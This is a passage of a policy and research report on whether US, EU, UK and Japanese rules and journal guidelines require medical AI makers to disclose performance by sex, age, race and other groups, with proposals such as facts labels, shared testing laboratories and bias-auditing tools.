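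The FDA marked the draft guidance "Not for Implementation" and its recommendations as nonbinding. For the 2026 fiscal year, the agency put the final version on its B-list, which covers guidance it publishes only if resources permit, and did not publish it that year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to its top priorities for the next 12 months. The guidance was still a draft in early December, and the final version will also be nonbinding.

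The FDA finished one AI guidance document in August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the guidance contains nonbinding recommendations on how a company should describe the changes it plans to make to a product after authorisation.

Past experience suggests that advice alone won't achieve much. In guidance from 2014 and 2017, the FDA recommended that device makers analyse and report their clinical results by sex, age, race and ethnicity. Most of the AI device summaries that auditors later read did not include these breakdowns.

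### A disclosure rule and its repeal

Another American rule, HTI-1, covers different software and made disclosure compulsory for a while. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). From January 2025, it required companies that make certified electronic health record software to describe any predictive tool they supply with it, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

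The description has 31 items, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Several items concern demographic groups. The company has to describe how well the training data represented patients by characteristics such as race, ethnicity, language, sex and date of birth. It also has to explain what it did to make the tool fair and give measures of fairness from its tests, though it may mark results from external data as unavailable. The information goes to the software's users, mainly hospitals and clinics, and companies don't have to publish it.

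Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hospitals rely on this software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. A company that lost its certificate could therefore lose most of its customers, which is a much stronger incentive than anything in the FDA's draft.

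ONC has now repealed these duties. It proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, and published the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in October 2026. The rule also ends the companies' duties to manage the tools' risks and keep the information up to date, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal government's auditor. The old duties were still formally in force in early December.

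Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules.

A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the model cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, which is a good response to the first reason. A purchasing committee can use a model card before the hospital signs the contract, even if no doctor opens it.

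The second reason is harder to judge because HHS's total estimated savings of $1.55 billion don't show how much the model cards cost. That figure covers the whole package, in which ONC drops 14 of its 60 certification criteria and revises seven others.

Many tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves nondiscrimination law as the only federal protection for patients affected by them. That law applies to organisations that receive federal money, such as hospitals, and doesn't require software companies to disclose anything.

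HHS also narrowed nondiscrimination law in 2026 with a rule that ends its use of disparate impact under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. If software misses more disease in Black patients, that is almost certainly a disparate impact its developers didn't intend.

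The repeal will have little direct effect on the products in the Osaka review, because HTI-1 covered only tools that came with the health record and most software that reads scans is a separate product. HTI-1 matters for radiology as a precedent, since it was the clearest American attempt to make companies tell buyers how a tool performs for different groups, and it lasted less than two years.

### The European Union

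The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a radiology product to have a CE mark. For most such software, the manufacturer must satisfy a notified body, an organisation that a government designates to check devices. The manufacturer must define the patients the product is for and assess the clinical evidence that it works for them. The instructions for use must give the intended patient groups and the product's performance. The regulation doesn't expressly require separate results by sex, age or ethnicity.

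Manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in class III, the highest risk class. Most radiology software is in a lower class, so its clinical evaluation stays with the manufacturer and the notified body, and the public does not see it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies medical devices as high-risk if they contain AI and need a notified body's approval. Their manufacturers must use training and test data that represent the intended patients well enough, and must examine the data for possible biases. The Act also lets manufacturers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

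The instructions that manufacturers give to hospitals must include, "when appropriate", the product's "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is meant to be used. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring the results that the Osaka group looked for. The technical file for the authorities must contain similar figures. A manufacturer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

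The EU AI Act's duties have three limits. Therule's phrase "when appropriate" lets manufacturers argue that a breakdown isn't needed. The figures go to hospitals and authorities, and manufacturers don't have to register medical devices in the Act's public database of high-risk systems. The duties were also not yet in force for medical devices in December 2026. They were originally due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest.

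A month later the Commission proposed a larger change, which would move medical devices to a different part of the Act. Most of the high-risk duties would then apply to them only if the EU wrote those duties into its device rules. A manufacturer deciding in 2026 whether to prepare results by group could reasonably doubt that it would ever need them.

### The United Kingdom and Japan

Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and are based on older EU law. They do not require publication of results by group, and Great Britain also accepts many CE-marked products. After an independent review of equity in medical devices in 2024, the British government said that applicants were being asked to submit descriptions of how they would address bias to its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

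The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada also published ten joint principles for medical AI in 2021. One is that users should receive clear information, including how the model performs for appropriate subgroups. None of the three regulators has made this a binding requirement for all AI devices.

In Japan, manufacturers submit their evidence to the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, and doctors and the public get the package insert. The inserts that Kikuchi and colleagues examined had no results by demographic group, so the agency evidently doesn't require inserts to include them. Japan's general AI law of 2025 sets out principles and has no fines.

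The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who informs whom | Groups named | If the information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) summary (US) | In force | Manufacturer informs the public | None | FDA can delay or refuse clearance |
| Special controls for radiology software (US) | In force | Manufacturer informs the FDA and users | Lesion, organ, disease stage, equipment | FDA can delay or refuse clearance |
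| FDA guidance on AI devices (US) | Draft, nonbinding | Manufacturer informs the FDA, users and the public | Race, ethnicity, sex, age | No direct penalty |
| HTI-1 (US) | In force until 28 December | Health record company informs users | Race, ethnicity, language, sex, date of birth and others | Company can lose certification |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | In force | Manufacturer informs the notified body, and users through the instructions | The intended patients | Notified body can refuse a certificate |
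| AI Act (EU) | Not yet in force for devices | Manufacturer informs authorities and hospitals | Groups on whom the product is meant to be used | Fines |
| Device regulations (Great Britain) | In force | Manufacturer informs the regulator or approval body | None | Manufacturer may have to supply more evidence |
| Package insert (Japan) | In force | Manufacturer informs doctors and the public | None | Nothing, judging by existing inserts |

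### What journals and guidelines ask of researchers

Journals ask for more than regulators do. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations thousands of journals say they follow, advises researchers to describe their participants by age, sex, ethnicity and other relevant characteristics. It also says that reporting results separately by characteristics such as age and sex "should be routine", and that authors should explain any compelling reasons for not doing so. Like the Osaka group, the committee argues that separate results let others pool the data for each subgroup across studies.

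This advice applies to all medical research and is older than most of the studies in the Osaka review, few of which followed it.

Guidelines written for AI studies are more detailed:

| Guideline | Intended for | What it asks about groups |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that develop or test prediction models | Differences between key demographic groups; performance "including for any key subgroups (e.g., sociodemographic)" |
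| STARD-AI (2025) | Studies of how accurately AI diagnoses disease | Participants' demographic characteristics; any assessment of bias and fairness |
| CLAIM (2020, updated 2024) | Papers on AI for medical images | Demographic characteristics of the patients in each dataset |
| FUTURE-AI (2025) | Everyone who builds, tests or uses medical AI | Likely sources of bias, data on the relevant characteristics, and tests for differences |
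| STANDING Together (2025) | People who assemble or use health datasets | Who is in the dataset and who is missing, how patients got their labels, and performance in relevant groups |

CLAIM, the checklist for imaging papers, has no separate item for results by demographic group. A researcher could complete it in full and still publish a paper that describes the patients well but gives only one overall sensitivity, which is the kind of paper the Osaka group criticizes.

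STARD-AI best fits the studies in the Osaka review because they compare a finished product with a reference standard. It builds on a 2015 checklist for all diagnostic studies, which required authors to say which analyses of variation in accuracy they planned in advance and which were exploratory. This helps readers spot chance findings from testing many groups. But the requirement covers "any" such analyses, so authors who did none had nothing to report.

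TRIPOD+AI asks directly for subgroup results but leaves authors to decide which subgroups are "key". STANDING Together gives more guidance. It asks researchers to choose groups that suit the product and where people will use it, so a Ugandan tuberculosis study could reasonably choose HIV status over race. It also asks dataset creators to document missing labels, which could help researchers who test products on archived image collections.

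*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, by López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, found 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting clinical AI in a search up to February 2026. It classed 88% of them as aimed at investigational use, meaning research rather than products already in clinics.

These guidelines are binding only if a journal or funder requires them. Some journals require authors to submit a completed checklist, but the requirement has little effect if authors can mark an item as not applicable and the editor doesn't ask why.

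### How well researchers follow the guidelines

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, reviewed 78 studies of AI that recognises the standard views in pregnancy scans. The median study met 64% of TRIPOD+AI and 71% of CLAIM. For DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early tests of AI in clinics, the median was 41% among the 16 studies to which it applied.

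These percentages don't measure how well researchers follow the guidelines, because many of the studies were published before the guidelines existed. At least 17 had appeared by the start of 2021, more than three years before TRIPOD+AI.

A total score is also a poor measure of demographic reporting, because subgroup performance is part of one of TRIPOD+AI's 27 main items. A paper could leave out every result by group and still score above 90%.

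Of the 78 studies in the fetal review, 11 (14%) compared accuracy between groups of mothers and 9 (12%) reported the mothers' ethnicity. The 14% is almost the same as the 15% in the Osaka review, although the two reviews cover different kinds of study and the fetal review includes papers up to April 2026.

Five of the 11 comparisons showed a statistically significant gap of more than five percentage points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. Researchers are more likely to check when they suspect a problem, so this proportion can't be generalized to all such models, but it does suggest that checking is worthwhile. None of the 78 studies had a predefined limit for an acceptable gap.

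Twelve of the studies corresponded to a device with FDA clearance or a CE mark. Only one of these disclosed both a complete model card and a similar card for its dataset. The sample is small, but the result fits the pattern in the FDA's summaries, where companies seldom volunteer this information.

Compulsory rules don't guarantee disclosure either. Many NIH-funded eye papers don't report patients' race. The researchers may have reported it to the funder and left it out of the paper. If so, they followed the rule, but readers still didn't get the information.

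### Is there a cycle of missing data and missing rules?

Walston and colleagues describe a cycle in which "there are no regulations because there is no data to base them on", while the data stay incomplete because no regulations require them. If they are right, either regulators must act on incomplete data or someone must provide the missing data without being required to.

ONC wrote its disclosure rule, and the EU passed the AI Act, without good evidence on which products are biased. Regulators don't need that evidence before requiring companies to disclose results by group, because disclosure is a way of getting it. They only have to show beforehand that gaps are plausible, and studies of research models had shown that by 2021.

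Missing data would be an obstacle to stricter rules. For example, a regulator that wanted to ban products whose sensitivity differs by more than five percentage points between women and men would need to know how many products would fail, how many patients each test would require, and whether the gaps come from the software or from differences in the disease. The published literature doesn't provide this information for most products.

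ONC's reasons for repealing its rule were cost, low use by clinicians and the role of other agencies, not a lack of data on bias. The EU's proposed delays are mainly meant to give companies more time and less paperwork. Political priorities seem to explain these decisions better than gaps in the literature do.

The second half of the claim, that data goes unreported when no rule requires it, has more support. The FDA's special controls name imaging equipment and lesion characteristics, and Japanese inserts sometimes give results by scanner but never by sex. Manufacturers may provide only what regulators ask for. This isn't conclusive, because companies also have a commercial reason to publish results by scanner. Hospitals want to know whether the software works with their own equipment.

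Disclosure can also increase without a new binding rule. The share of FDA summaries that reported race or ethnicity seems to have risen by 2024, before the FDA published its draft guidance. Questions from FDA reviewers or public criticism could have caused the rise.

The journal editors' committee has asked for results by age and sex for years, and the FDA has recommended them since the 2010s, but there is no consequence for leaving them out of a journal paper. A journal could change that on its own, without more data or a new law, by returning papers that have each patient's age and sex but give no results by group.

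### Results that regulators may hold but not publish

Regulators may know much more than the public does. The Osaka group counted published papers, and most audits of regulators covered public summaries. A company could have given the FDA a full table of sensitivity by sex, age and race, and neither the Osaka study nor those audits would have included it.

Regulators quite likely hold results by sex and age. The standard file format for medical images has fields for the patient's sex and date of birth, so a company can easily produce these results unless someone removed the information to protect patients' privacy. The format also has an optional field for ethnic group, but hospitals seldom fill it in, so regulators probably hold fewer results by race.

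Aidoc's FDA summary for its embolism product left out patients' demographics. Outsiders can't tell from it whether the FDA saw results by group, asked for them and found them too uncertain, or never asked.

If regulators hold these results, the first half of the cycle becomes even less convincing, because the people who write the rules would already have some of the data. It would also mean that someone has checked the products for differences between groups.

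However, unpublished results may be less informative than this suggests. If a company's test set has 100 women and 100 men with the disease, and the software detects about 90% of cases in each group, the difference in detection rates has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The FDA could therefore miss a gap that matters to patients.

To get this information, American hospitals, like anyone else, can request a company's 510(k) submission under freedom of information law, though the FDA first removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information. If the company promised to supply its data instead of writing a summary, it has 30 days to answer a request and can withhold the same kinds of information, but most companies choose the summary. Asking the manufacturer before buying is usually quickest, and Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write all 31 of ONC's former disclosure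 items into their purchase contracts.

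## Proposals for finding differences between groups

Walston and colleagues make four recommendations, none of which needs a new law. They want researchers to report demographic data even when they expect no difference, publish more studies of products on sale, deal openly with missing data, and choose keywords that make their papers easy to find. Other proposals rely less on published papers. Hospitals can test products themselves, and some newer methods look for faults without using sex, age or race.

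### The four recommendations

Researchers often leave out patient characteristics that seem irrelevant to the disease, but a network can pick up patterns that no doctor would expect, including signs of a patient's sex and race. Walston and colleagues therefore recommend giving demographic data in every study. As worded, the recommendation covers only the composition of the test set, which most of the studies they reviewed already gave for sex, but the rest of the paper makes clear that they want results by group too. This would take researchers little extra work if they already have each patient's sex and age. A company could fairly object that a table with a dozen small groups will contain gaps due to chance, which its rivals could advertise. A confidence interval beside each figure would largely address this objection, and results have to be reported before other researchers can pool them.

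The group's second recommendation is that journals welcome studies of products already in use, even when the manufacturer pays for them. Top journals prefer novel findings, so a paper showing that a product already in hundreds of hospitals works about as well as expected often ends up in an expensive open-access journal. Many hospitals can't afford this work but manufacturers can, though hospitals would probably still pay for it through higher prices.

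Companies may publish only favorable results. The Emory mammography study, which Lunit helped fund, partly eases this concern. The paper described performance as robust but also reported the results by race, so readers could reach a different conclusion. Such reporting doesn't help when a study is never published, but registering each study before it starts would at least let outsiders notice that one is missing.

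When demographic data are missing, the 2026 study suggests either a standard table that marks the unknowns or a second test on a benchmark dataset. If a hospital never recorded its patients' race, for example, researchers would test the product on those patients, then run the same version on a shared collection of scans with complete labels and enough patients in each group. Whoever assembles that collection bears most of the cost, and each later test is cheap.

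A gap on the benchmark may not match the gap at the hospital. Rafferty and Rajan's network did far worse on other hospitals' X-rays, so a difference of a few points between women and men could easily change too. Companies could also train their products on a public benchmark, and a good result would then mean little. The custodians can prevent that by keeping the images private and running the software themselves. A benchmark is the fairest way to compare products, because all of them read the same scans.

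The last recommendation is the easiest to follow. The standard subject terms in PubMed don't separate commercial products from research models, so the group asks authors to use the name of the product or manufacturer as a keyword, perhaps with "commercial product" or "FDA approved". The review's own keywords don't include "commercial product". New keywords won't help readers find papers already in print, and some researchers test software before it has a name, but the people who run product registers can link those papers to products by hand.

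### A sample facts label

The standard table could be a "facts label", a short panel like the nutrition label on food. The California Attorney General (2026) made the same comparison in a letter about ONC's model cards. The label below is for an invented tuberculosis product, Example CXR version 2.1, tested at a threshold of 0.5 on 3,000 adults at two Ugandan clinics, with sputum culture as the reference standard.

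| Group | Patients | With tuberculosis | Found | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 300 | 260 | 87% (82–90%) |
| Women | 1,600 | 120 | 102 | 85% (78–90%) |
| Men | 1,380 | 175 | 154 | 88% (82–92%) |
| Sex unknown | 20 | 5 | 4 | 80% (38–96%) |
| Under 40 | 1,500 | 130 | 118 | 91% (85–95%) |
| 40–64 | 1,100 | 120 | 103 | 86% (78–91%) |
| 65 and over | 360 | 45 | 35 | 78% (64–87%) |
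| Age unknown | 40 | 5 | 4 | 80% (38–96%) |
| HIV-positive | 450 | 90 | 70 | 78% (68–85%) |
| HIV-negative | 2,200 | 170 | 155 | 91% (86–95%) |
| HIV status unknown | 350 | 40 | 35 | 88% (74–95%) |

The label gives HIV status instead of race because that is more useful in Uganda. The 13-point gap between HIV-positive and HIV-negative patients is too large to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.003). The row for patients of unknown status lets readers check whether missing data could explain it. The software found 35 of these 40 patients and missed five. If the 35 were all HIV-positive and the five all HIV-negative, the gap would shrink to about five points. In the opposite case, it would grow to 19. The software did worse in HIV-positive patients either way, though chance could explain the smaller gap.

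A full label would need the same table for specificity and an update with each new version of the software. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to the evidence for heart products, suggests that such a document include the version history, so that doctors know whether an update has changed how the product behaves.

### Testing in hospitals and shared laboratories

Published tables are only one way to find a gap. The main alternatives detect different things:

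| Approach | What it can find that a published table can't | What a published table can show that it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at each hospital | Faults due to local scanners, settings and patients | Results for groups with few ill patients at that hospital |
| Shared laboratory | How products compare on the same hidden scans | Results from clinics outside the laboratory's network |
| Monitoring after deployment | Changes after an update or a new scanner | Whether a product has a gap before doctors start using it |
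| Search without preset labels | Poorly served patients whom no standard category describes | Whether the product works as well for women as for men |
| Audit of a dataset | Features that a network could use as shortcuts | How well a finished product performs |

To test a product before using it, a hospital runs it on stored scans from its own patients and compares the results with the known diagnoses. This can expose a drop in performance like the one at Emory, where Aidoc's embolism product had a lower sensitivity than the one listed in its FDA summary.

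Finding a gap between groups is much harder for one hospital. Suppose it sees 200 patients a year with a clot, half of them women. By the usual sample size formula, it would need about 17 months of scans to detect a ten-point difference in sensitivity between the sexes and nearly six years to detect a five-point one. Comparing a group that makes up a tenth of its patients with everyone else would take more than three years of scans, even for a ten-point gap. Some of those scans would come from machines the hospital has since replaced.

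Testing also takes staff. Larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals more often test their models locally for accuracy and bias, according to *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance*. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers a checklist to complete before buying and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that treat many low-income patients.

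Shared assurance laboratories would get around the shortage of patients. Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a nationwide American network of them in the journal *JAMA* in 2024. Several hospitals could contribute labelled scans, and a laboratory could run each company's software on all of them and publish the results. If ten hospitals each had 20 patients from a minority group with a particular disease, the laboratory would have 200. Walston and colleagues suggest using such a network to connect hospitals with people who want to evaluate products.

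Third-party certification needs funding, and a laboratory that depends on fees from companies has a reason to keep them happy. Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, objects that certification is costly and provides too little information about the individual patient. It proposes software that would compare each patient's scan with the product's training and testing data, so that a doctor could disregard the product if the scan looked unusual.

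The check could catch a scan from an unfamiliar machine. But the product may read an unusual scan correctly and misread one that looks ordinary. If the training labels missed a disease more often in women, the product could miss it in a woman whose scan closely resembles the training images. The check also can't replace a laboratory's results, because someone still has to find out how often the product misreads unusual scans.

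### Monitoring after deployment

Once doctors use a product, the hospital can track the share of scans the product flags in each group. Suppose it flags 80 of 1,000 women one month and 120 of 1,000 the next, after the hospital has bought a new scanner. Chance would rarely produce so large a jump, so the hospital would know within a month that something had changed. It would not know whether the scanner was the cause, because the disease might have become more common.

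Changes in sensitivity take longer to notice. If 2% of those women are ill, only 20 a month count towards sensitivity. The hospital also has to learn which patients the software missed, which can take years for a slow-growing cancer. As in the Emory embolism study, cases that both the software and the radiologists miss are never counted.

In 2024, 58.1% of American hospitals that used machine learning in their record systems said they evaluated it after deployment, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. These evaluations may not have compared women with men.

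### Searching for poorly served patients without labels

A product may work badly for patients who share no characteristic that a hospital records. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for such patients in 223,228 chest X-rays, extending the 2025 work on hidden groups described earlier.

The team first trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart. A second network, CLIP, trained on ordinary pictures and captions, summarised each X-ray's appearance as a list of numbers. A clustering program used those numbers and the first network's score to sort the X-rays into 15 groups. It did not use the patients' sex, age or race, or the correct diagnosis. The team formed the groups on one part of the data and measured performance on another, which had 22,281 images.

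Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the 15 groups. It ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded facts, such as sex, age, race, weight and the angle of the X-ray. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that their method exposes gaps that demographic analysis misses.

Much of the difference comes from how the groups were formed. Because the program used the network's own scores, one group consists almost entirely of images that the network flagged. In such a group, sensitivity has to be close to 100% and specificity close to zero, whoever the patients are; here they were 98% and 2%. The group's accuracy of 61%, the lowest of all, is about the same as the share of its images that showed an enlarged heart. Groups of images with low scores have low sensitivity for the same reason.

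Bissoto and colleagues also give doubtful advice based on another group, in which the network's sensitivity was only 10%. This group contained more men and more people with a high body mass index than the rest of the data, so the team suggest that hospitals send patients with these characteristics for manual review. But sensitivity was 48% for all men and 47% for all patients with severe obesity, compared with 47% overall. It may therefore be no lower for heavy men in general than for anyone else.

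Other results are more convincing. When the team added two artificial marks to the images, a bright line and a hospital tag, the program separated all four combinations of marks without any information about them. In the real data, a group with poor accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers, which suggests that the network was using pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart. After the team retrained the network to do better on that group, the average of sensitivity and specificity for pacemaker patients rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, so the increase could be luck.

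A hospital that relied on the search alone would also have missed a racial gap that an ordinary table shows. The network found 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in White patients, a gap far too large to be chance, but none of the 15 groups was strongly associated with either race. Several groups had no clear explanation, and two that looked alike in the records differed in sensitivity by 24 percentage points. An expert would have to look through the images to find out why.

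### The Johns Hopkins and FDA tool

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed G-AUDIT, a tool that examines a dataset instead of a product. *Data AUDIT* (2023) introduced an earlier version for medical images. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues described G-AUDIT in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), and it got press coverage in August 2026.

The tool looks for features that a network could use as shortcuts. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a ruler, which a cancer clinic often places beside a skin lesion to track its growth and a general clinic doesn't. A network trained on images from both can learn that a ruler means cancer.

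For a feature to work as a shortcut, it has to say something about the diagnosis, and the network has to be able to detect it in the image. G-AUDIT measures these as utility and detectability. Utility is based on mutual information, which is how much knowing the feature (A) reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis (Y):

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half the images in a dataset show cancer. Guessing a diagnosis is then like guessing a coin toss, so the uncertainty is one bit. Suppose also that half the images come from a cancer clinic, where 80% show cancer, and half from a general clinic, where 20% do. Knowing which clinic an image came from reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information between clinic and diagnosis is 0.28 bits. If cancer were equally common at both clinics, the mutual information would be zero. The team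 also adjust the result for chance.

Detectability is measured by training a network to predict the feature from the image, then testing it on images it has not seen. A network could use signs of cancer to predict which clinic an image came from, so when the disease affects how the image looks, separate networks are trained for images with and without it.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, excluding any with missing information. The table shows some of the results, on scales where zero means no connection.

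| Feature | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image height are probably proxies for the clinic or the camera. To test how much relying on them could hurt a network's performance, the team added an artificial mark to the images that correlated with the diagnosis about as strongly as the year and height do. They trained a network on these images, then reversed the correlation in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and a correlation would seldom reverse completely in a real hospital.

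The zero for skin colour means that skin colour gave no clue to the diagnosis in this collection, so a network had no reason to use it as a shortcut. A network could still do badly on patients with dark skin if the collection had few of them. The tool doesn't test for that, but a table of results by skin colour would show it.

Removing race as a shortcut doesn't rule out a racial gap. In a test on doctors' notes, medical specialty was a more useful clue than race or sex in two of three tasks. But about 95% of the pediatric patients at that hospital were Black, so a network that relied on specialty could still treat Black and White patients differently.

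G-AUDIT can check only features that someone has recorded. If nobody noted which images contain a ruler, it can detect the ruler only through a related feature that was recorded, such as the camera. An expert also has to judge the results, because a flagged feature may be a legitimate clue, as age is for many diseases. Tools of this kind can also raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 methods for finding shortcuts, and three reported one in artificial data that had none. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms.

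Developers could use G-AUDIT before training a network. Hospitals usually can't, because companies don't share their training data. But a hospital could run it on its own test set to check whether a shortcut might be inflating a product's results.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

Better tables will help patients only if someone acts on them. The closest test of whether people do is ONC's model cards, which American health record companies had to provide from January 2025. ONC proposed abolishing the cards that December, writing that it had no public evidence of benefits such as "removing deficient or untested algorithms" (Healthcare Dive, 2025). It also had no public evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened the information, according to the proposed rule, available on GovInfo.

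This is weak evidence that nobody used it. The duties were less than a year old, and a hospital employee who opens a model card inside the hospital's software leaves no public trace. ONC says that most clinicians lack the time or background to use the cards, citing an April 2025 letter from the trade association for the record companies, which were paying to comply. The association sent the letter less than four months after the duties began. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the agency misread the problem by treating transparency as paperwork.

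The experience is also weak evidence about radiology. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. Of those, 73% got none of it from their electronic health record vendor, so ONC's rule would not normally have covered it.

Among hospitals using machine learning, the share that assessed most or all of their models for bias rose from 45% in 2023 to 56.9% in 2024. This was before the model cards became compulsory, so access to the cards can't explain the rise, although hospitals may have been preparing for the rule. The survey results don't show whether any hospital rejected a product because of what it found.

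Buyers are given plenty of advice to use results by group, but evidence that these results affect purchases is hard to find. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four professional societies, tells buyers to check which patients a product was tested on, but notes that they may not be able to find out. In the United Kingdom, participants in a workshop described in *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* suggested that the health service's purchasing frameworks hold model cards and clinical evidence, so that each hospital would not have to ask for them separately.

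There is better evidence that manufacturers respond when outsiders find a gap. After Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm for allocating extra care disadvantaged Black patients, its manufacturer confirmed the result on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. That version reduced the measured bias by 84%, though the study doesn't show whether health systems received it.

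The clearest evidence that publishing error rates can lead companies to lower them comes from outside medicine. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. For darker-skinned women, the rates ranged from 21% to 35%. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test some months later, the same companies' rates were between 2% and 17%. Two companies that the first test had not covered had rates of 23% and 31%, which suggests that the publicity led the other three to improve.

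That test ran all the products on the same photographs and published the results by product name, so customers and journalists could see them. A shared benchmark for radiology products could do the same. ONC's model cards could not, because each company reported results on its own data and only had to show them to its customers.
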